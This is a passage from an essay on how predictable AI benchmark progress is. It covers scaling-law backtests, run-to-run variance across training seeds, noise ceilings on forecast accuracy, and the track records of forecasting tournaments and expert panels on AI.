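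Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied such changes on a larger scale in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, using thousands of publicly available models and six benchmarks. Most of these models had gone through post-training, further training after the main pass through text, for example to make a model follow instructions. Models with the same original compute can score very differently after post-training, so Zhang and colleagues predicted a boundary, the score that 98% of models with a given amount of compute should stay below.

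They divided the models into four periods between 2022 and March 2025, fitted the boundary to one period and tested it on the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models below the boundary stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. Too many new models beat the boundary in mathematics and, to a smaller extent, on a test of following instructions.

An error of two points is large when the target is 98%. If only 96% of models actually fall below the boundary, then 4% beat it, twice as many as intended, and those models matter most for forecasting the best performance. Using the same boundary for every model, regardless of compute, gave an average error of 3.6 points, compared with 2.2 for the S-shaped boundary. Zhang and colleagues also tested only amounts of compute that had appeared in the earlier period. The results therefore show how stable the relation between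 compute and scores was from one period to the next, but not whether it holds for larger models.

Changes that are small from one quarter to the next can add up. In a separate analysis of the whole period up to March 2026, Zhang and colleagues estimated that the boundary for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% in mathematics and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and one of the four stable benchmarks. Developers now train models of a given size on much more text, which raises their compute, so some of the rise is consistent with a stable relation between compute and scores. But the change in mathematics would be hard to explain that way.

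### A forecast for January 2026

A forecast published before the outcome is known is a stricter test than a backtest. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, published in February 2025, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues made such a forecast about AI agents, which are models that can use tools and take many steps to finish a task.

They first compared six methods on 38 existing models. Each method started from either training compute or release date. Some predicted the benchmark score directly, while others first predicted a general measure of ability. One such measure was a model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of two models and vote for the better one. The other was a common factor that they extracted from scores on several benchmarks. The typical errors for the best models, in percentage points, were:

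| Method | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through the common factor | 10.5 | 8.2 |

An intermediate step made forecasts from release date more accurate, whereas Krajewski and colleagues found that it made forecasts from compute less accurate. Their intermediate measure was loss, which reflects how well a model does tasks less directly than the Elo rating or common factor used in the release-date forecasts. However, forecasting from compute through Elo was the least accurate of the six routes, and the results are noisy because there were few leading models to test on. Some test periods lasted only two months.

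For the real forecast, Pimpale and colleagues predicted Elo ratings from release dates, then scores from Elo ratings, because ratings were available for nearly all the leading models. They forecast that in January 2026, a simple agent with basic tools would score 54% on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked set of real software problems. They expected 87% for the best agents, whose builders put much more work into tools and instructions.

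In November 2025, Anthropic reported a score of 80.9% for its new model, Claude Opus 4.5, so the forecast for the best agents was about six points too high. The typical error in the backtest was larger, at 9.5 points. Assuming no change would have given an error of almost 19 points, because the best public agent built on an earlier Anthropic model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had scored 62.2% when the forecast appeared. A fair test of the 54% forecast would require running newer models in the same simple agent.

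It is surprising that the forecast was too high, because Pimpale and colleagues had warned that it might be too low. They had fitted it almost entirely to models from before reasoning training, which they thought might speed up progress. One possible reason for the miss is that their S-curve assumed a perfect score was possible, but popular benchmarks often contain mislabelled or ambiguous questions, as Krajewski and colleagues point out. *Position* (2026), a paper on coding benchmarks, cites a post in which OpenAI explained why it had stopped using SWE-bench Verified to measure the best models. If some of the remaining problems were faulty, scores would have levelled off below 100% even as the models kept improving. Faster progress and a lower maximum could then have partly cancelled each other out.

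One score on one benchmark can't show that the method is reliable. The same forecast gave dates for reaching particular scores, and these were much less certain. It predicted a score of 90% on SWE-bench Verified around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. For matching human experts on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, the interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033. When a curve rises slowly or its slope is uncertain, a small error in the score becomes a large error in the date.

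### Training methods that no earlier model had used

All these methods are fitted to data from existing models, so they can't estimate the effect of a training method that none of those models used. Reasoning training is the clearest example. Before OpenAI's o1 appeared in September 2024, outsiders had almost no public results from which to estimate how much reasoning training would raise scores, or on which tasks. The same was true of o3, which followed within months.

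A large dataset can hide this gap. Hu and colleagues trained their network on 9,504 accuracy curves, but these came from 144 training runs in one series of models, all of which had only the initial training on text. The curves are good evidence of how scores change during such a run. None of them includes a switch to a new kind of training, so a low error on them doesn't show how large the error would be after a switch. Patel and colleagues did extend some of their measures through their model's later reasoning training, but only after seeing the first half of that training.

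Forecasts based on release date partly account for new methods, because past trends already include the effects of earlier ones. If new methods keep arriving at about the usual rate and bring similar gains, extending the trend can give a roughly correct forecast even if no one knows what the next method will be. A formula based on compute doesn't account for new methods unless the forecaster adds an allowance for them. The use of release dates may partly explain why the forecast for SWE-bench Verified did fairly well despite the arrival of reasoning models.

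The protection fails when a method helps much more than usual, or helps some skills far more than others. Reasoning training probably explains part of the rise in mathematics that Zhang and colleagues found. They say that a new training recipe could raise the boundary without any increase in compute, and that too many new models would then beat the old boundary. This is a sensible check, but it can only detect a change after it has happened.

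How much of this error was irreducible again depends on what the forecaster knew. Someone at OpenAI in early 2024 could have extrapolated from small experiments with reasoning training that outsiders could not see. Backtests on public data can help estimate what an outsider could have predicted, but the same test for an insider would need OpenAI's internal results from before o1.

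## Repeated training runs and the part played by chance

AI researchers can estimate an upper bound on predictability by creating cases that look identical to the forecaster and comparing their outcomes. A number called the seed determines the random choices in a training run, mainly the initial values of the model's parameters and the order of the training data. If researchers retrain a model with the same code, data and settings but a new seed, the variance between the runs' scores is irreducible error for anyone forecasting from the code, data and settings alone.

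Knowing the seed would hardly help, because in practice the only way to find out what a seed leads to is to train the model. Even then, a second run with the same seed may turn out differently. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) describes a tiny model with 12,000 parameters. For about a sixth of the seeds, whether the model learned to generalise changed with minute rounding differences caused by the order in which the computer adds numbers.

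### How much identical runs differ

Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, trained 45 language models and added five existing ones, giving ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The ten models at each size generally had similar accuracy. Only two of the fifty runs were outliers. Both were at the largest size, and their loss spiked during training and their accuracy fell sharply.

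Models with similar overall scores can still answer individual questions differently. Van der Wal and colleagues compared the answers that models trained with different random seeds gave to multiple-choice questions. Agreement was only about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. A model's overall score may therefore be much easier to forecast than its answer to a particular question.

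Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, looked for a cheaper way to measure this variation. They trained 20 models with a billion parameters, ten differing only in their initial values and ten only in the order of their data. They also measured how much scores moved between the last few checkpoints (saved copies of a model) of a single run. Benchmarks that varied a lot between checkpoints also varied a lot between runs, with an R² of 0.82 for initial values and 0.86 for data order. This allowed them to estimate noise for larger models that nobody had trained twice. The figures below are for the OLMo 2 family and give the standard deviation over the last 30 checkpoints as a percentage of the average score:

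| Benchmark | 1 billion parameters | 7 billion | 13 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 1.0 | 2.3 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 15.3 | 5.3 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 12.4 | 6.3 | 6.1 | 3.7 |

Relative noise in mathematics and programming scores shrinks as models get larger, at least partly because the noise is divided by a higher average score. But estimating noise from the checkpoints of one run could miss outlier runs like the two at 410 million parameters, because those checkpoints can't show that the whole run went badly.

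Heineman and colleagues also suggest that noise in the large model's score limits how small the error of a scaling-law forecast can reliably be, and that any forecast with a smaller error was lucky. Across 30 benchmarks, forecasts of a 13-billion-parameter model's score tended to be worse where that score was noisier, with an R² of 0.43.

Other studies differ in how stable training appears. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that benchmark accuracy varied greatly across eight seeds of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, even when the order of the data stayed the same. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three seeds of a three-billion-parameter model averaged 54.0, 54.3 and 54.5 across benchmarks. Averaging probably explains some of the contrast, since chance errors on different benchmarks partly cancel out. The same three models differed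 by 1.6 points on a single grammar test.

### When scores fall into two clusters

A standard deviation poorly describes runs that either succeed or fail. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 seeds for each model size. The smallest models all failed. At larger sizes, the scores formed a low cluster and a high cluster. The share of runs in the high cluster rose gradually with size, but the most common score jumped from low to high. A counting task with 250 seeds per size also produced two clusters.

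Researchers who train only one model of each size can easily mistake this gradual change for a threshold. Suppose the chance of success is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% at five successive sizes. Someone who trains one model at each size has a 57% chance of seeing a single jump from failure to success, which could come at any of the four steps. In nearly all the other cases, a larger model fails even though a smaller one succeeds.

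The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous measure of error, so the choice of metric doesn't fully explain them. There was also a real threshold at three layers, where successful runs first appeared, well before the point at which most runs succeeded.

Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so for a more realistic test Zhao and colleagues took an existing model with half a billion parameters, Qwen2.5-0.5B. They reset its final attention layer and its output layer with 80 different seeds, then trained it further on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When 5% of the mixture was MMLU, most runs scored close to zero. At 10%, the runs formed two clusters, one near zero and one at 25% or above. With the same mixture, all runs of a model three times as large scored around 25% or above. Guessing on MMLU gives 25%, so the clusters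 differed mainly in whether the model had learned to answer in the required format. Resetting two layers may produce a different spread from retraining the whole model.

Clusters make a large difference to forecasts. If a fraction p of runs land in the high cluster and the clusters are d points apart, the variance between clusters is p(1 − p)d². If the clusters are at 5% and 85% and equally likely, the standard deviation is 40 points, and the best forecast under squared error is 45%, a score that hardly any run gets. If 95% of runs land in the high cluster, the standard deviation falls to 17 points. Chance therefore matters most for skills that models of a given size have only just become able to learn.

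Chance also affects when a skill appears. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) used checkpoints from the fifty PolyPythias runs to find when each model could first complete a repeated string. All the models with 160 or 410 million parameters learned to do this, though at different points in training, while some of the smaller models never did. Larger models generally learned earlier.

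### Watching a run

The variation between seeds is irreducible only for forecasts made before training starts. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 two-layer models with identical settings on an artificial language. The models learned to copy repeated sequences between 5,650 and 7,400 steps into training. A simpler component, which attends to the previous token, formed a median of 975 steps earlier, and the runs formed it in almost the same order as they later learned to copy (a rank correlation of 0.98). A rule based on 15 of the runs gave forecast ranges 300 steps wide, which contained the true time for all 15 other runs.

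However, the rule depends on knowing how the skill develops. In another artificial language, where the simpler component was useful for other reasons, the rule gave a false alarm for all ten models that Howe had prevented from learning to copy. Van der Wal and colleagues had less success with early warning. They could identify poor runs from statistics of the models' parameters, but they couldn't predict them reliably until at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps were complete.

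### Reinforcement learning runs

Much recent progress in reasoning and agents has come from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts at tasks. Researchers have also begun to repeat these runs, though usually only three times. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reports standard deviations on a coding benchmark of about half a point or less for models with 32 billion parameters, and 0.7 to 1.0 for models with seven billion. In *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026), three nearly identical runs of an eight-billion-parameter agent differed by at most about two points. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) found a margin of about 0.02 in the level at which performance would plateau.

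Other results are less stable. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), where AI agents tried to improve a four-billion-parameter model, most standard deviations were between one and three points, but the largest was 6.9. Results can also fall into two clusters. In *Reinforcement Learning for Symbolic Equation Solving* (2026), runs with the same code, data and settings either learned to solve hard classes of equation or got stuck on the easiest class. Even with a change meant to fix this, two of eight runs got stuck.

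Three runs give a very imprecise estimate of how much scores vary. If scores follow a normal distribution and three runs have a standard deviation of 3 points, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation is 1.6 to 19 points. With ten runs and the same measured standard deviation, the interval would be 2.1 to 5.5 points.

### A worked upper bound

Even the same trained model can get different scores, because it may answer a question differently each time. For a model with accuracy p on a benchmark of N questions, the usual formula for sampling error is √(p(1 − p)/N). With 500 questions and an accuracy of 70%, this is 2.05 percentage points. The error is much larger on short tests. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine models 20 times each and found that scores on AIME'24, a 30-question mathematics test, varied by up to 15 points.

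Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, divides this error into variation from which questions are on the test and variation in the model's answers to the same question. If the forecast is about the score on a fixed set of 500 questions, only the variation in answers counts as noise. That noise reaches 2.05 points only if the model has a 70% chance of answering each question correctly. It is zero if the model always gets the same 350 right and the same 150 wrong.

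Suppose the standard deviation between seeds is 3 points, and the answers add the full 2.05. The noise variance is then 3² + 2.05² = 13.2. Suppose also that scores typically fall about 10 points above or below the reference trend, a variance of 100. With that trend as the baseline, the highest holdout R² that any method could expect is

1 − 13.2/100 = 0.87.

The safer figure is 1 − 9/100 = 0.91, which counts only the 3 points. The answers may add much less than the maximum. And if researchers measured the 3 points by testing each model once, the figure already includes variation in answers, so adding it again would count it twice. The ceiling depends much more on how far scores stray from the trend:

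| Standard deviation between seeds | Scores 10 points from trend | Scores 5 points from trend |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 0.96–1.00 | 0.82–0.99 |
| 1 point | 0.95–0.99 | 0.79–0.96 |
| 3 points | 0.87–0.91 | 0.47–0.64 |

The lower figure in each range includes the full sampling error, and the higher one leaves it out. If scores were typically 10 points from the trend and forecasters did no better than the trend, this much noise could explain only a small part of their failure. When scores stay within a few points of the trend, chance could account for half the variance or more, and even an excellent forecaster would get mediocre results. Testing each model several times would reduce the variation from answers but not from training.

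### From small models to the frontier

Almost all of this evidence comes from models far smaller than the best ones, and researchers often don't repeat even modest runs. *SPICE* (November 2026) used one seed per configuration for models of up to 551 million parameters and cited other recent studies that had done the same because of the cost. A laboratory has much more reason not to repeat a run that takes up a large share of its computers for months.

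Some evidence suggests that larger models vary less between training runs. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that late in training the predictions of larger models with different seeds became more alike again, while those of smaller models never did. The coding models with 32 billion parameters also varied less than those with seven billion. But this may not hold for a frontier model's newest skills. If success depends on chance mainly when a model is barely capable of a skill, the skills that forecasters most want to predict could be the least certain, however large the model is.

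Developers also choose which results to publish. If the standard deviation between runs is 3 points and a developer releases the best of three, the published score will average about 2.5 points higher than a typical run, with a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. For a skill that a run has a 30% chance of learning, five attempts give an 83% chance of at least one success. Choosing among checkpoints has a similar effect, and *DyJR* (2026) warns that choosing them by benchmark score can make results look too good. Published results therefore vary less than single runs, but selection adds uncertainty for outsiders who don't know how many attempts the developer made.

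Repeated runs also leave out the larger uncertainty about new training methods. The bounds of 0.87 and 0.91 apply to someone who already knows the method, the data and the amount of compute. The ceiling for someone forecasting a year ahead can't be higher and is probably much lower, but repeating training runs can't show by how much.

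## Forecasting tournaments and expert panels on AI progress

Human forecasters can account for information that a curve fitted to past models leaves out, such as rumours of a new training method. If they do this well, their forecasts should come closer than any simple formula to the best accuracy that public information allows. Their record on AI benchmarks is mixed, and in most of the large misses, models did better than forecasters expected.

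From 2021 to 2023 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, tracked the benchmark scores predicted by AI experts and by superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in earlier forecasting contests, mostly about world politics. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), both groups' predictions were much too low on benchmarks such as MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, also found that forecasters in a tournament on the website Metaculus had underestimated benchmark progress, even though they could win money for accuracy.

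### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 80 experts, 32 of them in AI, and 89 superforecasters for a tournament on threats to humanity. Participants had incentives to forecast accurately and to share their best arguments. Yet Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion, neither group had changed the other's views much.

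The tournament had 172 questions, of which the institute could score 38 by mid-2025. Three were about the best scores on AI benchmarks: MATH, the knowledge test MMLU, and QuALITY, which has questions about long passages of text. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the results models went on to reach:

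| Benchmark | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |

Giving a low probability to one result that then occurs is weak evidence of poor forecasting. Doing so three times is stronger evidence, but how much stronger depends on whether the results were independent. If they were, the superforecasters' figures imply a chance of 0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201, or about 1 in 740, that all three would occur. But a model that does well on one of these tests usually does well on the others. If the results were as closely linked as possible, the chance would be 7.2%, the smallest of the three figures. For the experts, the same two calculations give 2.3% and 21.4%. The superforecasters were badly surprised on either assumption, while the experts may have been only moderately unlucky.

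Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The superforecasters seem to have expected less change, which made them less accurate than the experts on AI but more accurate on climate technology, where both groups were too optimistic. For example, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50.

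Individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute then took the median forecast on each question. This raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, so much of the individual error must have varied from person to person and cancelled out. There was weak evidence that the median forecasts beat the "no change" rule, but none that they beat the trend rule. These comparisons are weak evidence about how the trend rule would have done on the AI questions alone, because they cover every subject, and many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or rare events that didn't happen, which favours simple rules.

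### The AI 2025 survey

Forecasters did much better on most of the benchmarks in a later survey, which covered a single year. The website AI Digest asked people around the start of 2025 to forecast the best scores by the end of that year, and 421 took part. They were not typical of AI researchers or the public. Most had some professional or academic experience in AI, but usually five years or less, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI reports these results:

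| Benchmark | Score first listed | Score after o3 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55.0% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | – | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | – | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2.0% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

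RE-Bench scores are not percentages. A score of 0 matches the code the model starts with, and 1 matches a human expert.

The survey has two columns of starting scores because OpenAI's o3 raised some of them just before or during the forecasting. On FrontierMath, the median forecast was about 30% too low before o3 and about 10% too high after it, so respondents became more accurate with the new information but slightly overreacted to it.

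The largest miss was on Cybench. Epoch AI suggests two causes, based on the reasons a few dozen respondents gave. Some expected the tasks to be hard instead of extrapolating from existing scores. Many also thought companies would avoid reporting high scores on a hacking test because these would attract scrutiny. Forecasters could have at least partly avoided both mistakes with what people knew at the time, although a company's willingness to publish is hard to predict.

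On SWE-bench Verified, the median forecast was 88% and Pimpale and colleagues' statistical extrapolation gave 87%. Both were too high, as scores reached only about 80%. Epoch AI doubts that faulty questions held scores down. It cites estimates that only 5–10% of the questions are faulty, and in its own tests 87% of the problems have been solved by at least one model.

Two of the results are less clear-cut. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the question was settled using a somewhat different test from the one people had made forecasts about. For FrontierMath, the starting score of 24% came from OpenAI, while the final score of 40.7% came from Epoch AI, whose own tests of o3 gave at most 18.7%.

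Some respondents also gave 80% intervals. Averaged over the five benchmarks, 81% of these intervals contained the result, almost exactly the 80% expected from well-calibrated forecasts. But everyone who answered a question was scored on the same outcome, so the evidence is closer to five observations than to hundreds.

The forecasts were less accurate outside the benchmarks. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion, which included out-of-date revenue for OpenAI. Epoch AI puts the true starting figure at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth. If forecasters had expected the same growth from the correct starting figure, they would have predicted $21.8 billion, so the out-of-date figure would explain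 about 40% of the error. The rest came from underestimating growth, which was 4.8-fold.

Respondents also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models. OpenAI raised them for cybersecurity (median forecast 60%), model autonomy (65%), and chemical, biological and nuclear risks (30%). These median forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than always answering 50%. Nobody can fully score the 2026 edition of the survey until the year is over.

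### How the baseline changes the verdict

Epoch AI did not calculate a holdout R² for the survey, but its table contains enough information to do so for the four benchmarks scored in percentages. The median forecasts missed by 7.1, 20, 12.6 and 0.7 points, so their total squared error is 50 + 400 + 159 + 0.5, or about 610. The score depends on what this is compared with:

| Baseline | Squared error of baseline | Holdout R² of median forecast |
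|---|---|---|
| No change from the scores first listed | 6,691 | 0.91 |
| No change from the scores after o3 | 4,886 | 0.88 |
| Average gain, added to the scores first listed | 315 | −0.93 |
| Average gain, added to the scores after o3 | 1,226 | 0.50 |

Against "no change", the forecasts look excellent, but that is an easy baseline to beat when scores are rising quickly.

The average gain is a much harder baseline to beat. The four benchmarks rose by 25.9, 47, 48.1 and 38.7 points from their first listed scores, an average of 39.9. Adding 39.9 to each starting score gives predictions with about half the squared error of the respondents' forecasts. Nobody could have used this baseline in January, because the average was known only at the end of the year, but it still helps separate two skills. Respondents judged AI's overall improvement well, with forecasts that implied an average gain of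 33.4 points, but were poor at judging which benchmarks would improve most. They expected the smallest gain on Cybench, which had the second-largest.

The Fragile Families Challenge tested only how well teams predicted differences between families. AI forecasters also have to predict the average, which is often what people care about most.

The last row of the table shows how much such verdicts can depend on the starting point. If we start from the scores after o3, the gains range from 9.2 to 48.1 points, because o3 had already produced much of the year's improvement on two benchmarks. The average gain then predicts individual results badly, and the same forecasts score 0.50 instead of −0.93. These figures are all rough, since there are only four benchmarks, but the same data can support or contradict the claim that AI progress in 2025 was predictable, depending on what forecasters had to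 predict and how well a simple rule would have done.

A trend fixed in advance would be a fairer baseline than any of these. For SWE-bench Verified, Pimpale and colleagues' extrapolation could serve as one, although they published it in February, after many respondents had answered. The extrapolation missed by 6.1 points and the survey median missed by 7.1, so human judgement did not improve on the extrapolation for this benchmark.

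### A panel of experts

Since June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has regularly surveyed a larger group, known as LEAP. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel. Matthew Salganik, who led the Fragile Families Challenge, is a co-author. LEAP has 339 experts, including leading computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy specialists, as well as superforecasters and members of the public. For many questions, panellists give a 25th percentile, a median and a 75th percentile, and explain their reasons.

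These answers make it possible to compare how uncertain each expert is with how much the experts disagree. Suppose expert i's forecast has a mean of μᵢ and a variance of σᵢ². If we combine all the experts' forecasts into one distribution, with equal weights, its variance is

total variance = average of σᵢ² + variance of μᵢ.

If one expert expects a score of 30% and another 50%, each with a standard deviation of 10 points, the average variance within experts is 100. The variance between their means is also 100, so uncertainty and disagreement each make up half of the total variance.

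Murphy and colleagues found nearly the same split in the real forecasts. Across all the questions that let experts express uncertainty, 49% of the variation was within experts and 51% between them. The shares differed somewhat by subject:

| Question | Within experts | Between experts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of US work hours assisted by AI, 2030 | 53% | 47% |
| Share of US ride-hailing trips in self-driving cars, 2030 | 53% | 47% |
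| Share of new drug sales from AI-discovered drugs, 2030 | 41% | 59% |
| Share of new drug sales from AI-discovered drugs, 2040 | 48% | 52% |

The variance within experts reflects how uncertain each expert thinks the outcome is. Experts can be overconfident or too cautious, so this variance may differ from the irreducible error. Disagreement between experts is a better guide to avoidable learning error, since experts who made the best use of the same information would all agree. But the split was calculated before the outcomes were known, so it can't show how far the experts were from the truth.

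Some results have already exceeded the forecasts. The best FrontierMath score was 19% when LEAP began, and the median expert expected 75% by the end of 2030. Only 23% gave a median forecast of 90% or more for that date. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports a score of 94% by September 2026. More than three-quarters of the experts' median forecasts for 2030 were therefore too low over four years before the deadline. Todd, who is on the panel, was more optimistic than most but still forecast only 32% for the end of 2026.

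Another LEAP question was about LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems. Todd forecast a score of 23% for the end of 2026, well above the average panellist's forecast, but by Todd's account models had reached 53% by the end of 2025. However, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that a quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60% on the benchmark's hard problems by 2030.

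The pattern continued in the spring of 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that a model measured before the survey closed had already come close to the panel's median forecast for the time horizon at the end of the year.

This list over-represents forecasts that were too low, because progress can overtake them years early, whereas a forecast that is too high can't be proved wrong until its date arrives. LEAP's early results will therefore make the panel look more biased towards slow progress than it may turn out to be. The FrontierMath miss is too large for this to explain, but a full assessment has to wait until more questions reach their dates. On one question that has, the share of work tasks assisted by AI at the end of 2025, most panellists expected 4%, and Todd gives the result as 5.7%.

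### Which groups came closest

Todd also compared several groups of forecasters over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts underestimated it less. Mostly, only the leaders of AI companies were too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd thinks that what they expected within six months usually happened in six to 18 months.

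Todd also made five formal forecasts. Three were within the stated range or on course to be, and the other two were much too low. The article gives two reasons for the misses. Benchmark progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last, so Todd often chose a number halfway between the old and new trends. Todd had also misjudged low scores, where a rise of a few percentage points can reflect a lot of underlying progress.

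The ranking is informative but rough. The groups did not all answer the same questions. LEAP members gave numbers with dates, while company leaders mostly made public statements that leave a lot of room for interpretation. All the forecasts also cover the same period of rapid progress, which favours anyone who always predicts rapid progress. If progress had slowed in 2025, the ranking might have been reversed without any difference in the forecasters' skill.

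*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, made numerical predictions and described AI systems taking over AI research and becoming superintelligent by the end of 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By July 2026, they had revised this to about 75% using more data. The 65% figure also depends on the method of averaging. It combines categories of predictions, whereas the mean over individual predictions was 75% and the median was 84%.

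The scenario was too fast on most measures, but it underestimated revenue. Its leading company had annualised revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, while Todd puts Anthropic's actual figure at around $65 billion.

### Bias, information and noise

A group's average error can't by itself show how accurate its forecasts could have been, because it combines avoidable mistakes with missing information. In 2021 Ville Satopää and colleagues proposed the Bias-Information-Noise model to separate the two. They developed it for the tournaments on world politics in which the original superforecasters became known, and concluded that training, teamwork and selecting talented forecasters had improved accuracy largely by reducing noise.

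The model applies to events that either happen or don't. Each event has a hidden score, Z*, which varies from event to event with a variance of 1. The event happens if Z* is above zero. A forecaster doesn't see Z* but has an impression of it, Z. Three quantities describe how good the impression is:

- Information, γ, is the covariance between Z and Z*. It runs from 0, for a forecaster who knows nothing relevant, to 1, for one who could predict every event.
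- Bias, μ, is how far Z is above or below Z* on average.
- Noise, δ, is the part of the variance of Z that has nothing to do with the event.

The forecaster treats the impression as if it had no bias or noise, and states the probability Φ(Z / √(1 − γ)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Researchers estimate the three quantities from many forecasts and outcomes. They can then calculate how accurate the forecaster would be with the same information but no bias or noise. If half of all events happen, the expected Brier score in that case is

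1/4 − arcsin(γ) / (2π).

This is 0.25 with no information and 0 with complete information. Here are four imaginary forecasters of such events:

| | Information | Bias | Noise | Average forecast | Expected Brier score | Best score with the same information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Ben | 0.50 | −0.5 | 0 | 31% | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Chloe | 0.50 | 0 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.23 | 0.17 |
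| Dev | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0.21 | 0.21 |

Ben and Dev have the same score, but Ben knows more. Ben consistently underestimates the chance that events will happen, giving an average forecast of 31% for events that happen half the time. Correcting for this could improve Ben's score to 0.17. Dev can improve only by getting new information.

The model could therefore estimate the ceiling for a tournament on AI, whereas the best score gives only a lower bound on it. But there are two serious obstacles.

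The model measures the information forecasters actually used. If a tournament's participants all ignored a public graph that would have helped them, the model would probably record this as low information, as if the graph had never existed. But by the definitions used for the ceiling, the graph was in their information set and ignoring it was learning error. The estimated best score is therefore another lower bound on what was predictable from public information, although higher than the raw score.

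The other obstacle is that there are too few events. To be reasonably confident that Ben is biased (an average error of at least two standard errors), we would need about 20 independent events. The 2022 tournament had four AI results, if we count a question on olympiad gold medals. With a correlation of 0.5 between each pair, those four carry about as much information as 1.6 independent ones. Asking about more thresholds on the same benchmarks would add many forecasts but few independent outcomes.

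The AI 2025 survey has the same problem. Its forecasts for the four percentage benchmarks were 6.6 points too low on average, and subtracting this average from every error would remove 28% of the total squared error. But the errors ranged from 20 points too low to 7 points too high, so the average has a standard error of about six points, even if we treat the benchmarks as independent. We therefore can't tell from the survey whether its respondents were biased.

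### When everyone misses in the same direction

Forecasters are not necessarily biased when nearly all of them are too low, because even the best possible forecasts can all be wrong in the same direction. Suppose that in January two futures are equally likely. In one, progress continues at its old rate and adds 20 points to each of ten benchmarks. In the other, progress is faster and adds 40. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is a gain of 30 points on every benchmark. If the faster future arrives, all ten forecasts will be ten points too low, even though the forecaster made no mistake. Adding a thousand more forecasters with the same information would not reduce this error.

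This is close to Todd's account of early 2025, when uncertainty made it reasonable to choose a number between the two trends. An analyst who applied the Bias-Information-Noise model to that year alone could easily mistake the result for bias.

Later forecasts can help distinguish the two explanations. After a year on the faster trend, the forecaster in the example should expect a gain much closer to 40 points. One who still predicts 30 has a correctable bias. Todd reports correcting both mistakes by the end of 2025 and forecasting more accurately afterward. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that, in Steinhardt's forecasting project, machine-learning researchers were better calibrated in the second year, while superforecasters' predictions were still too low. Both groups could see the first year's results, so at least some of the superforecasters'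 second-year error was probably avoidable. With only two years of data, the researchers may also have been lucky.

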